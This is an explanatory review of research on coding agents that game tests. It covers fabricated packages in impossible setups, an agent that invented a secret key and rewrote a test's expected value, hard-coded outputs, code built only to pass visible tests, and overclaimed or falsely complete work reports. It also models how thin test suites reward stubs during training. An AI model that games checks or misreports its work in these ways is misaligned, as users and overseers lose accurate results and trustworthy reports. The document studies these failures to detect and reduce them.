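*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification, for example by requiring a prime-number checker to reject 7. The agent is told that the specification takes priority, so a correct solution fails the tests, and the share of tasks the agent passes is its cheating rate.

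Matter first used two existing systems for setting up projects, Repo2Run and SetupX. Each is a harness, the program that connects a model to a computer and controls which actions the model can take. Repo2Run counts a project as ready once the testing tool can import and list the tests, without running them, so a package of empty functions with the right names could pass this check. SetupX uses additional models to look for problems and judge them.

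In the first runs, no rule forbade replacing a package. The models, which included GPT-4o, Qwen3.5 Plus, DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, tried to install the package normally. When that failed, they fabricated it in almost every run, and both harnesses reported success. Most of the agents never opened the file that explained where the package came from.

Matter also changed four real projects from SetupX's benchmark. In three, Matter removed a publicly available component, and SetupX found the right one each time. In the fourth, nonebot2, Matter added a security check much like `verify`, in which a test compared a signature with a value derived from a secret key that was not in the project.

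SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then made one up. It wrote a package that returned the made-up key and changed the expected signature in the test to match. The test passed because the agent had supplied both sides of the comparison. This is a single case, and the prompt did not forbid the behaviour, but it suggests that the behaviour is not limited to small artificial projects.

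### Rules and a way to stop

Matter then added a rule to the prompt for SetupX, running on Qwen3.5 Plus. The rule forbade writing, stubbing, mocking or reimplementing a missing package, and identified reporting that the setup was impossible as the correct outcome. The agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs without the rule and in 15 of 24 runs with it. Of the other nine runs, only five ended in a refusal, and four hit the step limit.

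The wording around the rule may have mattered. The agent fabricated the package in 6 of 8 runs with the original prompt and in 3 of 8 with the prompt cut to about a third of its length, though that difference could easily be chance. A later experiment shows how noisy these results are. The rule was again in the prompt, but the agent was also shown the project's instructions at the start, and it fabricated the package in all 12 runs.

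Putting the rule in the project's instructions had little effect. Agents fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs with the rule and in 24 of 24 without it, and many didn't open the instructions file. Some agents that knew the rule reasoned their way around it. One noted that it was not allowed to write a stub but that the tests needed the package, and concluded that making a stub was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

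To test other remedies, Matter built a simpler harness with one tool for running commands and another for finishing. It ran Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna on two impossible projects and, as a control, a third that could be set up honestly. Matter made the impossible projects more realistic because an agent had remarked that an earlier one looked like a test. Asking the agent to report whether the tests pass, instead of asking it to make them pass, made no difference. It fabricated the package in all 24 runs with either wording.

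Matter then tried a reporting tool and a written policy against reward hacking, both from an earlier study by Francesca Gomez, and a strict prompt adapted from *ImpossibleBench*. The table gives the number of runs out of 16 in which the agent fabricated the package.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
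| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with an explicit ban on stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with the ban, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A strict prompt with the ban, telling the agent to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The strict prompt and the tool, with the run ending once the agent reports | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool had no effect by itself because neither model used it. The general policy, which forbade "mock or fake data" but did not mention packages, also had no effect by itself. The numbers fell sharply once the agent had both a ban that named the behaviour and a way to stop and report. Every run on the control project succeeded and no agent reported a problem there, so the remedies did not lead agents to give up on work they could do.

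The strict prompt was enough for Luna, but for Qwen, having a way to stop seems to have mattered too. With the strict prompt alone, Qwen fabricated the package in 3 runs and hit the step limit in the other 13. When it also had the tool and the run ended as soon as it reported, Qwen reported the problem in 15 runs and hit the limit in one. The drop from 3 fabrications to 0 is too small to distinguish from chance. Matter also didn't test the strict prompt and tool without the automatic ending, so it's unclear how much the ending contributed.

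Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found something similar with GPT-5, a 2025 model. According to Matter, a strict prompt cut its cheating rate on repository tasks only from 66% to 54%, while letting it ask for human help cut the rate to 9%.

The remedy's effect also depended on the harness. Matter added the combination from the last row of the table to Repo2Run and SetupX, using Qwen and the same two impossible projects. In SetupX, the agent passed the tests in 15 of 16 runs without the remedy, in 7 when it could report through an added text command, and in none when every action, including reporting, was a structured tool call. In Repo2Run, the agent still passed in 13 of 16 runs with the same structured tool calls. That number fell to 0 only after Matter also replaced the prompt, which stressed passing the tests, and removed the reminder to pass them that the harness gave after every step.

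One student ran these small experiments, comparing at most two models at a time and mostly using two impossible projects. Zero fabrications in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 17%. The fabrication rates apply only to setups with no honest solution, so they don't show how often an agent would fake a package that it could have installed with more effort.

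## What happens when an agent builds only what the tests exercise?

Unlike a placeholder or a mock, the sha256-only `verify` from the first section works unless a caller asks for another algorithm, so a reviewer could easily approve it. Partial implementations of larger programs can look just as acceptable, but they often lack the code that should connect one feature to another.

### Features that work only one at a time

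*SpecBench*, from researchers at the company Weco AI, measures how far such programs fall short. It gives an agent a written specification, starter code containing stubs, and a visible test suite to run while it works. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000. Together they have 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 hidden ones.

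The hidden tests mostly combine features that the visible tests check one at a time, and they add no requirements beyond the specification. Every task's reference solution passes both suites, so a complete program would score 100% on each.

The researchers tested Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running a range of other models. Each agent worked inside a search program that repeatedly prompted it for new versions and selected which one to develop further. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible score under all three search programs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

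On the SQL database task, agents often wrote a separate handler for each SQL command. Each handler worked by itself, so the program passed the visible tests. But the handlers didn't share information about tables and columns, and a query like this one needs them to:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
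HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The query matches employees to departments, counts the employees in each department, and keeps the departments with more than five. It fails because the `GROUP BY` handler has no record of the column it has to group by, which the `JOIN` handler added. One program built this way scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones.

Gaps were larger on larger tasks. The abstract gives an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points for the 90th percentile, so the figure describes the worst runs, not the typical one. The paper reports that the average gap also grows but doesn't give a rate. "Code size" means the length of the reference solution, which explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines. Among tasks over 25,000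 lines, it reached 100 points, which means passing every visible test and no hidden one.

The researchers attribute the trend to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. The visible test suites also don't grow with the tasks. The shortest tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the longest have 54, although the longest have reference solutions about nine times the size. That is about one visible test per 100 lines on the short tasks and one per 840 on the long ones. But larger programs are also harder to write, and an agent making an honest effort would fail more hidden tests on them too, so the trend can't separate the two effects.

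In the most blatant run, on the C compiler task, the agent stored the expected output of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. The researchers sorted the programs by type and found that features that worked only in isolation and unhandled edge cases accounted for much more of the gap between visible and hidden scores.

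### Do more visible tests help?

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test covers them, adding such tests should help. Weco's researchers tried this while keeping the hidden suite the same. In one version, they added some tests that combined features to the visible suite, and in another, they added combinations about as hard as the hidden ones.

When agents could see combination tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The paper concludes that richer tests help when an agent could do the work but has had no signal to do it, and that they can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

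The SQL result is encouraging but rests on only 11 hidden tests. If they count equally, a change of 26 points is about three tests. A gap can also shrink even if the program does no better on the hidden tests, because harder visible tests are likely to lower the visible pass rate.

The C compiler result is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of conflicting tests. That alone would lower the visible score and narrow the gap between the visible and hidden scores. Since the gap widened, the hidden score must have dropped by more.

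Even a large test suite can miss a whole kind of behaviour. Weco's researchers also ran *SpecBench*'s C compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its development was independent of *SpecBench* and relied on the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs that compiler developers use to check their work. The finished compiler passes the whole torture suite.

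Claude's C Compiler scored 97.8% on *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Almost all of the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Claude's compiler accepted a program that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters, and another that has a `break` outside any loop. GCC, a standard C compiler, rejects both. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly but never checks that invalid ones cause an error, just as the one-test suite for `verify` doesn't include a forgery.

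The 14.5-point gap is far smaller than the median gap of 55 points for agents working alone on the same task under one of the search programs. The comparison is biased in favor of Claude's compiler, though, because 150 of the task's 299 hidden tests come from the torture suite.

### A library that nothing calls

The hidden tests in *SpecBench* can expose the missing work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied a requirement that the tests didn't check. The three Microsoft researchers asked agents to rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts for web pages. The agents had to port the component from the React framework to another, Angular, with the original source code as the specification. The task required a reusable library of building blocks that other programmers could assemble into their own tables.

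The 222 tests opened a browser, clicked and typed, and checked that the new table behaved like the old one. A library has no page of its own to click on, so the tests ran on a demo page that the agent built. The agent could never read the tests' code, but in two of the three set-ups it could run them and see each test's name and result.

The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, three times each in every set-up, for 18 runs. They then read the delivered code to see whether the demo page actually used the library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

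| Set-up | Claude's scores out of 222 | GPT's scores out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests available, as "a development aid, not as the goal" | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests available, with a looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

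Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. With access to them, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests, but in seven of those the demo page implemented some of the library's features itself. Of the 48 combinations of run and feature (12 runs, four features), the library's version was present but unused in 12 and absent in eight. One GPT run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library.

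The same thing can happen to `verify`, if the tests reach it only through the web handler from the previous section:

```python
# signing.py
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    raise NotImplementedError

# handler.py
import hmac

def handle_payment(message, signature, key):
    expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    if hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature):
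        return 200
    return 403
```

The handler accepts valid signatures and rejects forged ones, so any test that only sends it requests will pass. But a second service that imports `verify` will crash. The mocked handler test from the previous section would catch this, because it requires exactly one call to `verify` and this handler makes none.

Ma and colleagues checked their reading of the code by replacing the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, then rerunning that feature's tests. Mutation testing uses the same idea. One GPT run and one Claude run had each passed all 29 tests for resizing columns. With the library's resizing code gone, the GPT run still passed all 29 because its demo page had its own copy, while the Claude run passed only 17. None of the 12 features whose library code the demos didn't use lost any passing tests, and the three features that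 did use the library's code lost between 7 and 15.

Access to the tests also seems to have led Claude to skip other work. Each of the three Claude runs without access produced a package file for publishing the library and 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests. None of the six runs with access produced either, including the four whose demo pages used the library throughout.

The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a proper library and scored in the range of the runs that had no access. The researchers infer that agents go wrong when they engage with the tests, not just when the tests are available. One run is weak evidence for that, and the study covers only one task, one harness and two models. The prompts in the two set-ups with tests also differ in several ways, so the results don't show which wording made the difference.

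A user who wanted a page with a working table would be better off with the 222-point demo than with a library that lacks 40 behaviours. But the task asked for a library, and no score on these tests could show whether the agent had delivered one.

### Stopping when their own tests pass

Agents also leave work incomplete when nobody gives them a test suite. In Ma and colleagues' runs without access to the suite, the agents wrote unit tests that never opened the table in a browser. One Claude run considered testing in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". It missed 33 interactive behaviours that unit tests can't check.

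*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes the same habit on other tasks. In 75.3% of the failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a proxy, such as a helper function or a stub. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's own test while the live service kept its old behaviour.

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a more calculated version of this behaviour, seen while training and evaluating such agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, and declares the task done as soon as they pass. Fu says that forcing the agent to keep going or giving it better training examples helps a lot, but that the cause is still unclear. This is one practitioner's account, so we can't tell from it how common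 the behaviour is.

*FeatureArc* (2026), in which agents add features to a project stage by stage, found that an agent's own passing tests were weak evidence that the new feature worked. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing.

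*FeatureArc* also shows that many of these failures are not shortcuts. It examined 239 stages in which the agent started from working code, tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but still failed the hidden ones. The main problem was a missed case or a partial implementation in 24.3% of these stages, and faulty logic or a misread specification in 54.4%. An agent can repeat faulty logic or a misreading in its own tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that in most of its failures, the code passed the tests the agent had generated but failed the project's own.

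### Reward hacking or unfinished work?

Researchers disagree about what to call a program that passes the tests but lacks the required behavior they don't check. *SpecBench* says any positive "reward hacking gap" reflects an agent "gaming the proxy", but it also says the SQL program with the 65-point gap "is not the agent deliberately reward hacking". Both statements can be true only if reward hacking doesn't require intent.

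Suppose the one-test suite for `verify` is visible and the four-test suite from the first section is hidden. The sha256-only version scores 100% on the visible suite and 75% on the hidden one, so its 25-point gap counts as reward hacking, even if the programmer just forgot the `algorithm` argument. Claude's C Compiler has a gap too, although nobody optimised it against the visible tests. The gap is reliable evidence that the visible score overstates the program's quality, but it doesn't show why.

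Ma and colleagues call the behaviour they observed "building to the test" and reject the label "reward hacking". They associate reward hacking with exploiting a faulty or leaky measure, and they argue that their tests were neither. A correct table passes all 222 tests, the agents couldn't read the test code, and no prompt told them to treat the tests as the goal.

By that standard, the sha256-only `verify` isn't a reward hack, because its single test isn't faulty either. The reference solution passes it and nothing leaks. But `return True` passes the same test, and most people would call that a hack. The definition works only if one can say when a test that checks too little counts as faulty. Ma and colleagues treat incomplete tests as normal, which makes this hard to decide.

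Fu also rejects the label, but on the grounds that the agents that stopped early didn't rewrite assertions, hard-code expected values, quit the program before a test could fail, or tamper with the reward. Fu prefers "reward seeking", a term from OpenAI and Apollo Research, for a model that forms a belief about what its grader rewards and acts on that belief. A model can seek reward without exploiting a loophole, and it can also exploit a loophole out of habit, without thinking about the grader.

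Under this definition, the code alone can't show whether the agent was reward seeking. Ignoring `algorithm` counts as reward seeking if the agent expected the grader to use only the default and ignored it for that reason, but not if the agent overlooked the argument.

| What the label requires | The sha256-only `verify` | `return True` |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between visible and hidden scores (*SpecBench*) | Yes | Yes |
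| Exploiting a faulty or leaky test (Ma and colleagues) | No, if a thin suite counts as honest | No, if a thin suite counts as honest |
| A known trick, such as hard-coding the expected value (Fu) | No | Yes |
| Values copied from the tests, or a fixed answer designed to pass them (*Countdown-Code*) | No | Yes |
| Acting on a belief about the grader (reward seeking) | Depends on the agent's reasoning | Depends on the agent's reasoning |

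Evidence about an agent's intent has to come from the record of its work, which is often incomplete. In *Building to the Test*, one GPT agent wrote partway through that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", then delivered a library without selection, sorting or resizing. Evidence of intent is rarely much clearer than this, but the researchers could read only summaries of the models' reasoning, because the providers encrypt the full text.

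Ma and colleagues consider two explanations for why an agent puts the library's features in the demo page. The agent may lack integrity, if it knows the page is only a way of testing the library, or competence, if it doesn't realise this. They think the remarks about the tests favour the first explanation. They think the final messages, which describe a complete library, favour the second, because the agent may not have noticed the gap. The final messages seem weaker evidence than they suggest, because an agent that knew about the gap and wanted to appear finished would write the same message.

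It usually helps to ask separately what the code does, why the agent wrote it that way, and what the agent told the user. Hidden tests can show much of what the code does. There may be no reliable way to learn why the agent wrote it that way. Checking what the agent told the user is often easier, because its message can be compared with the record of its work.

### What the agent tells the user

A partial implementation does much less damage if people know that it is partial. This version of `verify` supports exactly as much as the sha256-only one:

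```python
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    if algorithm != "sha256":
        raise NotImplementedError("only sha256 is supported")
    expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    return hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature)
```

A caller who asks for sha512 now gets an error that names the problem, while the silent version would reject valid signatures without explanation. Both versions fail the sha512 test, so both score 75% on the four-test suite and have the same *SpecBench* gap. Neither the gap nor a pass-rate reward improves when the agent reports what is missing.

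Agents often don't disclose that they built only what the tests exercise. Three of the GPT runs in *Building to the Test* ended with messages that listed or implied features the library lacked or the demo never used. In the run that delivered one file and no library, the agent reported "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and 222 passing tests.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims of this sort. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. Another 71 promised some behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle, as an agent would if it said the sha256-only `verify` supports every algorithm. In one case an agent wrote "All tasks complete" after two tests had passed. Its code was supposed to ensure that certain database indexes existed, but it returned early whenever a table's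 key already spanned several columns. These are counts of false claims, so they don't show what share of all reports contain one.

*AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on two trial cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. These results suggest that users can believe an agent that admits to unfinished work but should check one that claims to have finished.

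Two larger studies measure how often agents misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced OverclaimBench, which asks an agent to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service. The files all fit in the model's context window, so the task is feasible. The researchers define overclaiming as reporting something in the final response that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. They can check which files the agent opened, so they don't need to guess its intentions.

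The check was lenient, since a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its helpers. Even so, in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, at least one file went entirely unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

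Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review had gaps.

OverclaimBench tests reviewing rather than writing code, so its rates don't carry over directly to partial implementations. It also uses large file sets with the evidence spread across them, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. It has only five scenarios, which are plausible but demanding.

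*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, provides the best evidence from ordinary use. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge 8,600 real coding sessions against a written rubric. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce staff's own work. Under the rubric, an agent oversold its work if a reasonable user would come away with too favourable an impression even though the agent had accurate information available. The rubric doesn't require proof that the agent lied on purpose.

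| Sessions | Judged for overselling | Oversold in some way | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case was severe if it was flagrant, such as when the agent's reasoning acknowledged that a claim was false, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict before it became final. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a project's integration tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion.

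The large difference between the two groups of sessions suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, so the figures are weak evidence about newer models. Overselling also covers more than misreported partial work. An agent oversells, for example, when it says a page works but had no way to open it.

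Transluce probably missed many of the quieter cases. Its researchers found "lying by omission" hard to detect because the judge has to go through the whole session to establish what the agent left out. Suppose an agent writes the sha256-only `verify`, runs the one test, and tells the user only that all tests pass. Transluce's rubric treats an accurate report of a test result as honest. OverclaimBench would count similar silence about an unread file as misleading, but it can do so only because its researchers know in advance every file the agent was supposed to read.

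## Why do thin test suites reward such code?

If the reward depends only on whether a program passes the test suite, training treats all passing programs alike. With the one-test suite for `verify`, the reference solution, the sha256-only version and `return True` all earn the full reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whichever of them it writes. This can happen without any intent to cheat or awareness that the program is wrong.

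How much wrong code the trained model writes therefore depends on the tests and also on what the model tended to write before training.

### A worked example

Suppose a model solves a task correctly in 5% of its attempts, writes a passing stub in 1%, and fails the tests in the other 94%. A simple training rule multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, say 10, leaves failing programs alone, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

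| Round of training | Correct | Passing stub | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 1 | 32.5% | 6.5% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 14.4% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 16.4% | 1.5% |
| Limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

The factor of 10 affects only the speed. The rule always multiplies the shares of correct code and the stub by the same amount, so their ratio stays at 5 to 1 and the stub ends up as 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%, of attempts. The pass rate climbs from 6% to nearly 100%, but only 83% of the final attempts are correct.

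On a harder task, the model might write correct code in 0.1% of attempts and a passing stub in 5%. After training, the stub makes up 5/(0.1 + 5), or about 98%, of attempts. The pass rate again approaches 100%, so the two training runs look much the same on a chart. Correct code rises only from 0.1% to about 2% of attempts.

Even if the test suites for both tasks are equally thin, the second does more damage, because the model rarely solves that task and can learn the most from training on tasks it rarely solves.

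### What the example assumes

The ratio stays fixed only if the update depends on nothing but the reward. One common training objective has exactly this property. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with the drift measured by a quantity called KL divergence. The best possible model under that objective gives each program y this probability:

```
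p(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z
```

Here p0 is the starting probability, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every program with a reward of 1 gets the same factor, exp(1/β), so the ratio between the probabilities of any two passing programs stays the same.

Some training recipes leave out the penalty. *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, Agentica's model card for a 14-billion-parameter coding model, lists its removal among the changes made to GRPO. Without the penalty, the more common passing program tends to increase its lead. In the plain policy gradient, the basic form of this training, each passing attempt reinforces the program it produced, so a program that turns up more often is reinforced more. If the three outcomes in the example each have one adjustable score, the stub on the easier task drops below 1% by the time 99% of attempts pass.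 On the harder task, correct code falls to about 0.05%, half its starting rate. The 17% and 98% are therefore illustrations, and real training could produce higher or lower figures.

The example also assumes that a stub and a correct program earn the same reward, but stubs are short and run quickly, and many rewards favour speed at least a little. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's reward requires the code to pass within a time limit, which a stub never exceeds.

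In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs that were both correct and fast. When speed counted for more, the models began to strip out class wrappers and other structure that a caller might need but that slows the program slightly. Programs without this structure still passed the training tests and ran a little faster. Chambon and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to having removed instruction-following examples from their earlier training data.

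The model also has to produce a program before training can reward it, but the program can be very rare at first. In *Steering RL Training*, an experiment on reward hacking with LeetCode problems, Qwen 3 4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses before training, and began to do so regularly once it had found the loophole during training. On a task where 5% of the code is correct at first, the fixed-ratio rule would predict that a hack starting at 0.09% ends up at less than 2%. So either many of the problems were ones the model almost never solved, or the update favoured the hack in some other way.

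### What partial credit and extra tests change

Partial credit helps only if the stub fails at least one test. On the four-test suite from the first section, `return True` scores 0.5, so under the rule above its probability grows by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10) each round, while the probability of correct code grows by a factor of 10.

On the harder task, assuming that all other attempts fail every test, this happens:

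| Round | Correct, pass-rate reward | Stub, pass-rate reward | Correct, binary reward | Stub, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 28% | 45% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The stub gains for a while under the pass-rate reward, then loses out. Under the binary reward it never gains. But correct code can gain under either reward only if the model produces a correct program. At the start, only 1.6% of groups of sixteen attempts contain at least one correct program, while 56% contain at least one stub. Nearly every group would therefore give the model nothing to learn from under the binary reward, and most early updates under the pass-rate reward would reinforce the stub. If those updates crowd out the rare correct attempts, the recovery in the table may never happen.

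A new test helps only if it rejects wrong programs that the suite accepts, and how much it helps depends on how often the model writes them. Suppose 5% of the model's attempts at `verify` are correct, 1% are `return True`, 3% are the sha256-only version, and only these pass the original test. Then 4 of every 9 passing attempts (44%) are wrong. A test with a forged signature rejects `return True` and lowers that share to 3 in 8 (38%). A test with a valid sha512 signature rejects the sha256-only version and lowers it to 1 in 6 (17%). Using both tests lowers it to zero. A hundred more tests with valid sha256 signatures would leave it at 44%, because both wrong versions pass them.

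A security reviewer would rightly worry more about `return True`, but in this example the sha512 test stops more incorrect solutions from being rewarded, because the model more often makes the mistake that test catches.

A bad extra test can reward a stub over a correct program. Suppose someone adds a test that `verify` must accept a signature written in capital letters. The reference solution computes lower-case text, so it rejects that signature and fails the test, while `return True` passes. Under the binary reward, the stub would then be the only one of these programs to get any reward. Checking each new test against the reference solution prevents this error, but a test that passes the check can still fail a correct program that differs from the reference in a way the task allows.

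### Why coverage does not settle the matter

Coverage, which programmers often use to judge a suite, measures which lines ran but not whether any assertion depended on the result. The one-test suite would pass a filter that discards training tasks whose suites have low coverage, because its single test runs every line of the reference `verify`.

Measuring line coverage on the submission doesn't catch such code either. The test runs the one-line body `return True`, so coverage is 100%. The sha256-only version also reaches 100%, because its flaw is that it never uses `algorithm`, and line coverage only measures whether existing lines run.

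Coverage can even be higher for a program that doesn't report its limits. The version that raises an error for any algorithm except sha256 has four lines in its body, and the test runs three of them, which gives 75% coverage. Deleting the check that warns the caller raises coverage to 100%.

The result also depends on how the author laid out the code. Suppose the reference solution handled two algorithms like this:

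```python
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    if algorithm == "sha512":
        expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha512").hexdigest()
    else:
        expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    return hmac.compare_digest(expected, signature)
```

The original test never runs the sha512 line, so a coverage report would reveal the missing test. The shorter reference solution passes `algorithm` to a library, so its coverage report would not reveal the same gap. Neither report would show that the suite never tests a forged signature.

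So low coverage is much more informative than full coverage. Software engineers have long asked whether this also holds for large programs, and Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) ran the best-known study of the question, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, along with the developers' tests. From each program's tests they drew random subsets of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, 1,000 of each size, for a total of 31,000 suites. They then generated mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate fault, and counted how many each suite detected.

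They compared coverage with two scores. The first was the share of all mutants that a suite detected. The second counted only mutants in lines the suite ran, so it measured how well the suite checked the code it reached. This score is closer to the problem with `verify`, whose test runs every line but checks very little.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if coverage and detection rank the suites in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be opposite. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the first score. For the second, it was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four of the programs and −0.35 in the fifth, a database called HSQLDB, where suites with higher coverage ran a lot of extra code without detecting many of the faults in it.

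But larger suites have higher coverage and detect more faults, so Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size. Every correlation fell, generally to moderate for the first score and low for the second. For Joda Time, a date library, τ went from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 on the first score, so coverage was still informative there. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches and combinations of conditions, did no better than line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes advise using coverage to find under-tested code, not as a target.

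Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Identifying these by hand would have taken too long, so Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant that survived the developers' full suite was one of them, and excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants on that basis. This matters for thin suites because the study also lost any real faults among those mutants, which no existing test checks for. They also warn that few of their random suites reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship.

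Other researchers disputed the conclusion. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) examined many open-source projects and found that line coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite detects. That finding applies to a developer who has one suite and wants to know if it is any good. The dispute also reached Hacker News and Reddit, and in *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015) a mutation analysis researcher wrote of being "somewhat concerned" by those discussions.

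The most thorough reply to Inozemtseva and Holmes came six years later, with Holmes as a co-author. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that holding the number of tests fixed is a mistake. Developers write tests to cover something, and the number of tests follows from that. Coverage and size are so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, so the weaker correlation proves little about which of them matters. Some of their other criticisms concern studies that recorded only whether a suite found one particular fault, and apply less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used a score.

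Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real bugs from Java projects. For each bug, they built test sets from the developers' tests. They added a test to some sets only if it covered something new, and to others only if it detected a new mutant. At equal size, choosing tests by coverage was at least as good as choosing them by mutants, and both beat choosing at random, until the tests had covered everything coverable. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice of further tests, but mutants still could. The most effective strategy was to choose tests by coverage first and then switch to mutants.

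A single test of `verify` leaves no more coverage to gain. This is consistent with both sides of the argument, since Chen and colleagues defend coverage as a guide to which test to add next, not as proof that a suite is complete.

Both studies also used faults that resemble ordinary programming mistakes, in code that people had meant to be correct. `return True` is much further from the reference solution than a one-line mutant. A model trained on a suite also produces more of whatever wrong code passes it, so a suite that catches most accidental bugs can still be a poor reward.

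### Training with better tests

Developers of coding models already treat thin suites as a problem. *DeepCoder* (2025) describes how Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the model whose card Agentica published. They found that some popular collections of coding problems were too easy and others had many flawed or missing tests, which gave "null or misleading reward signals" and made training unstable. They kept about 24,000 problems.

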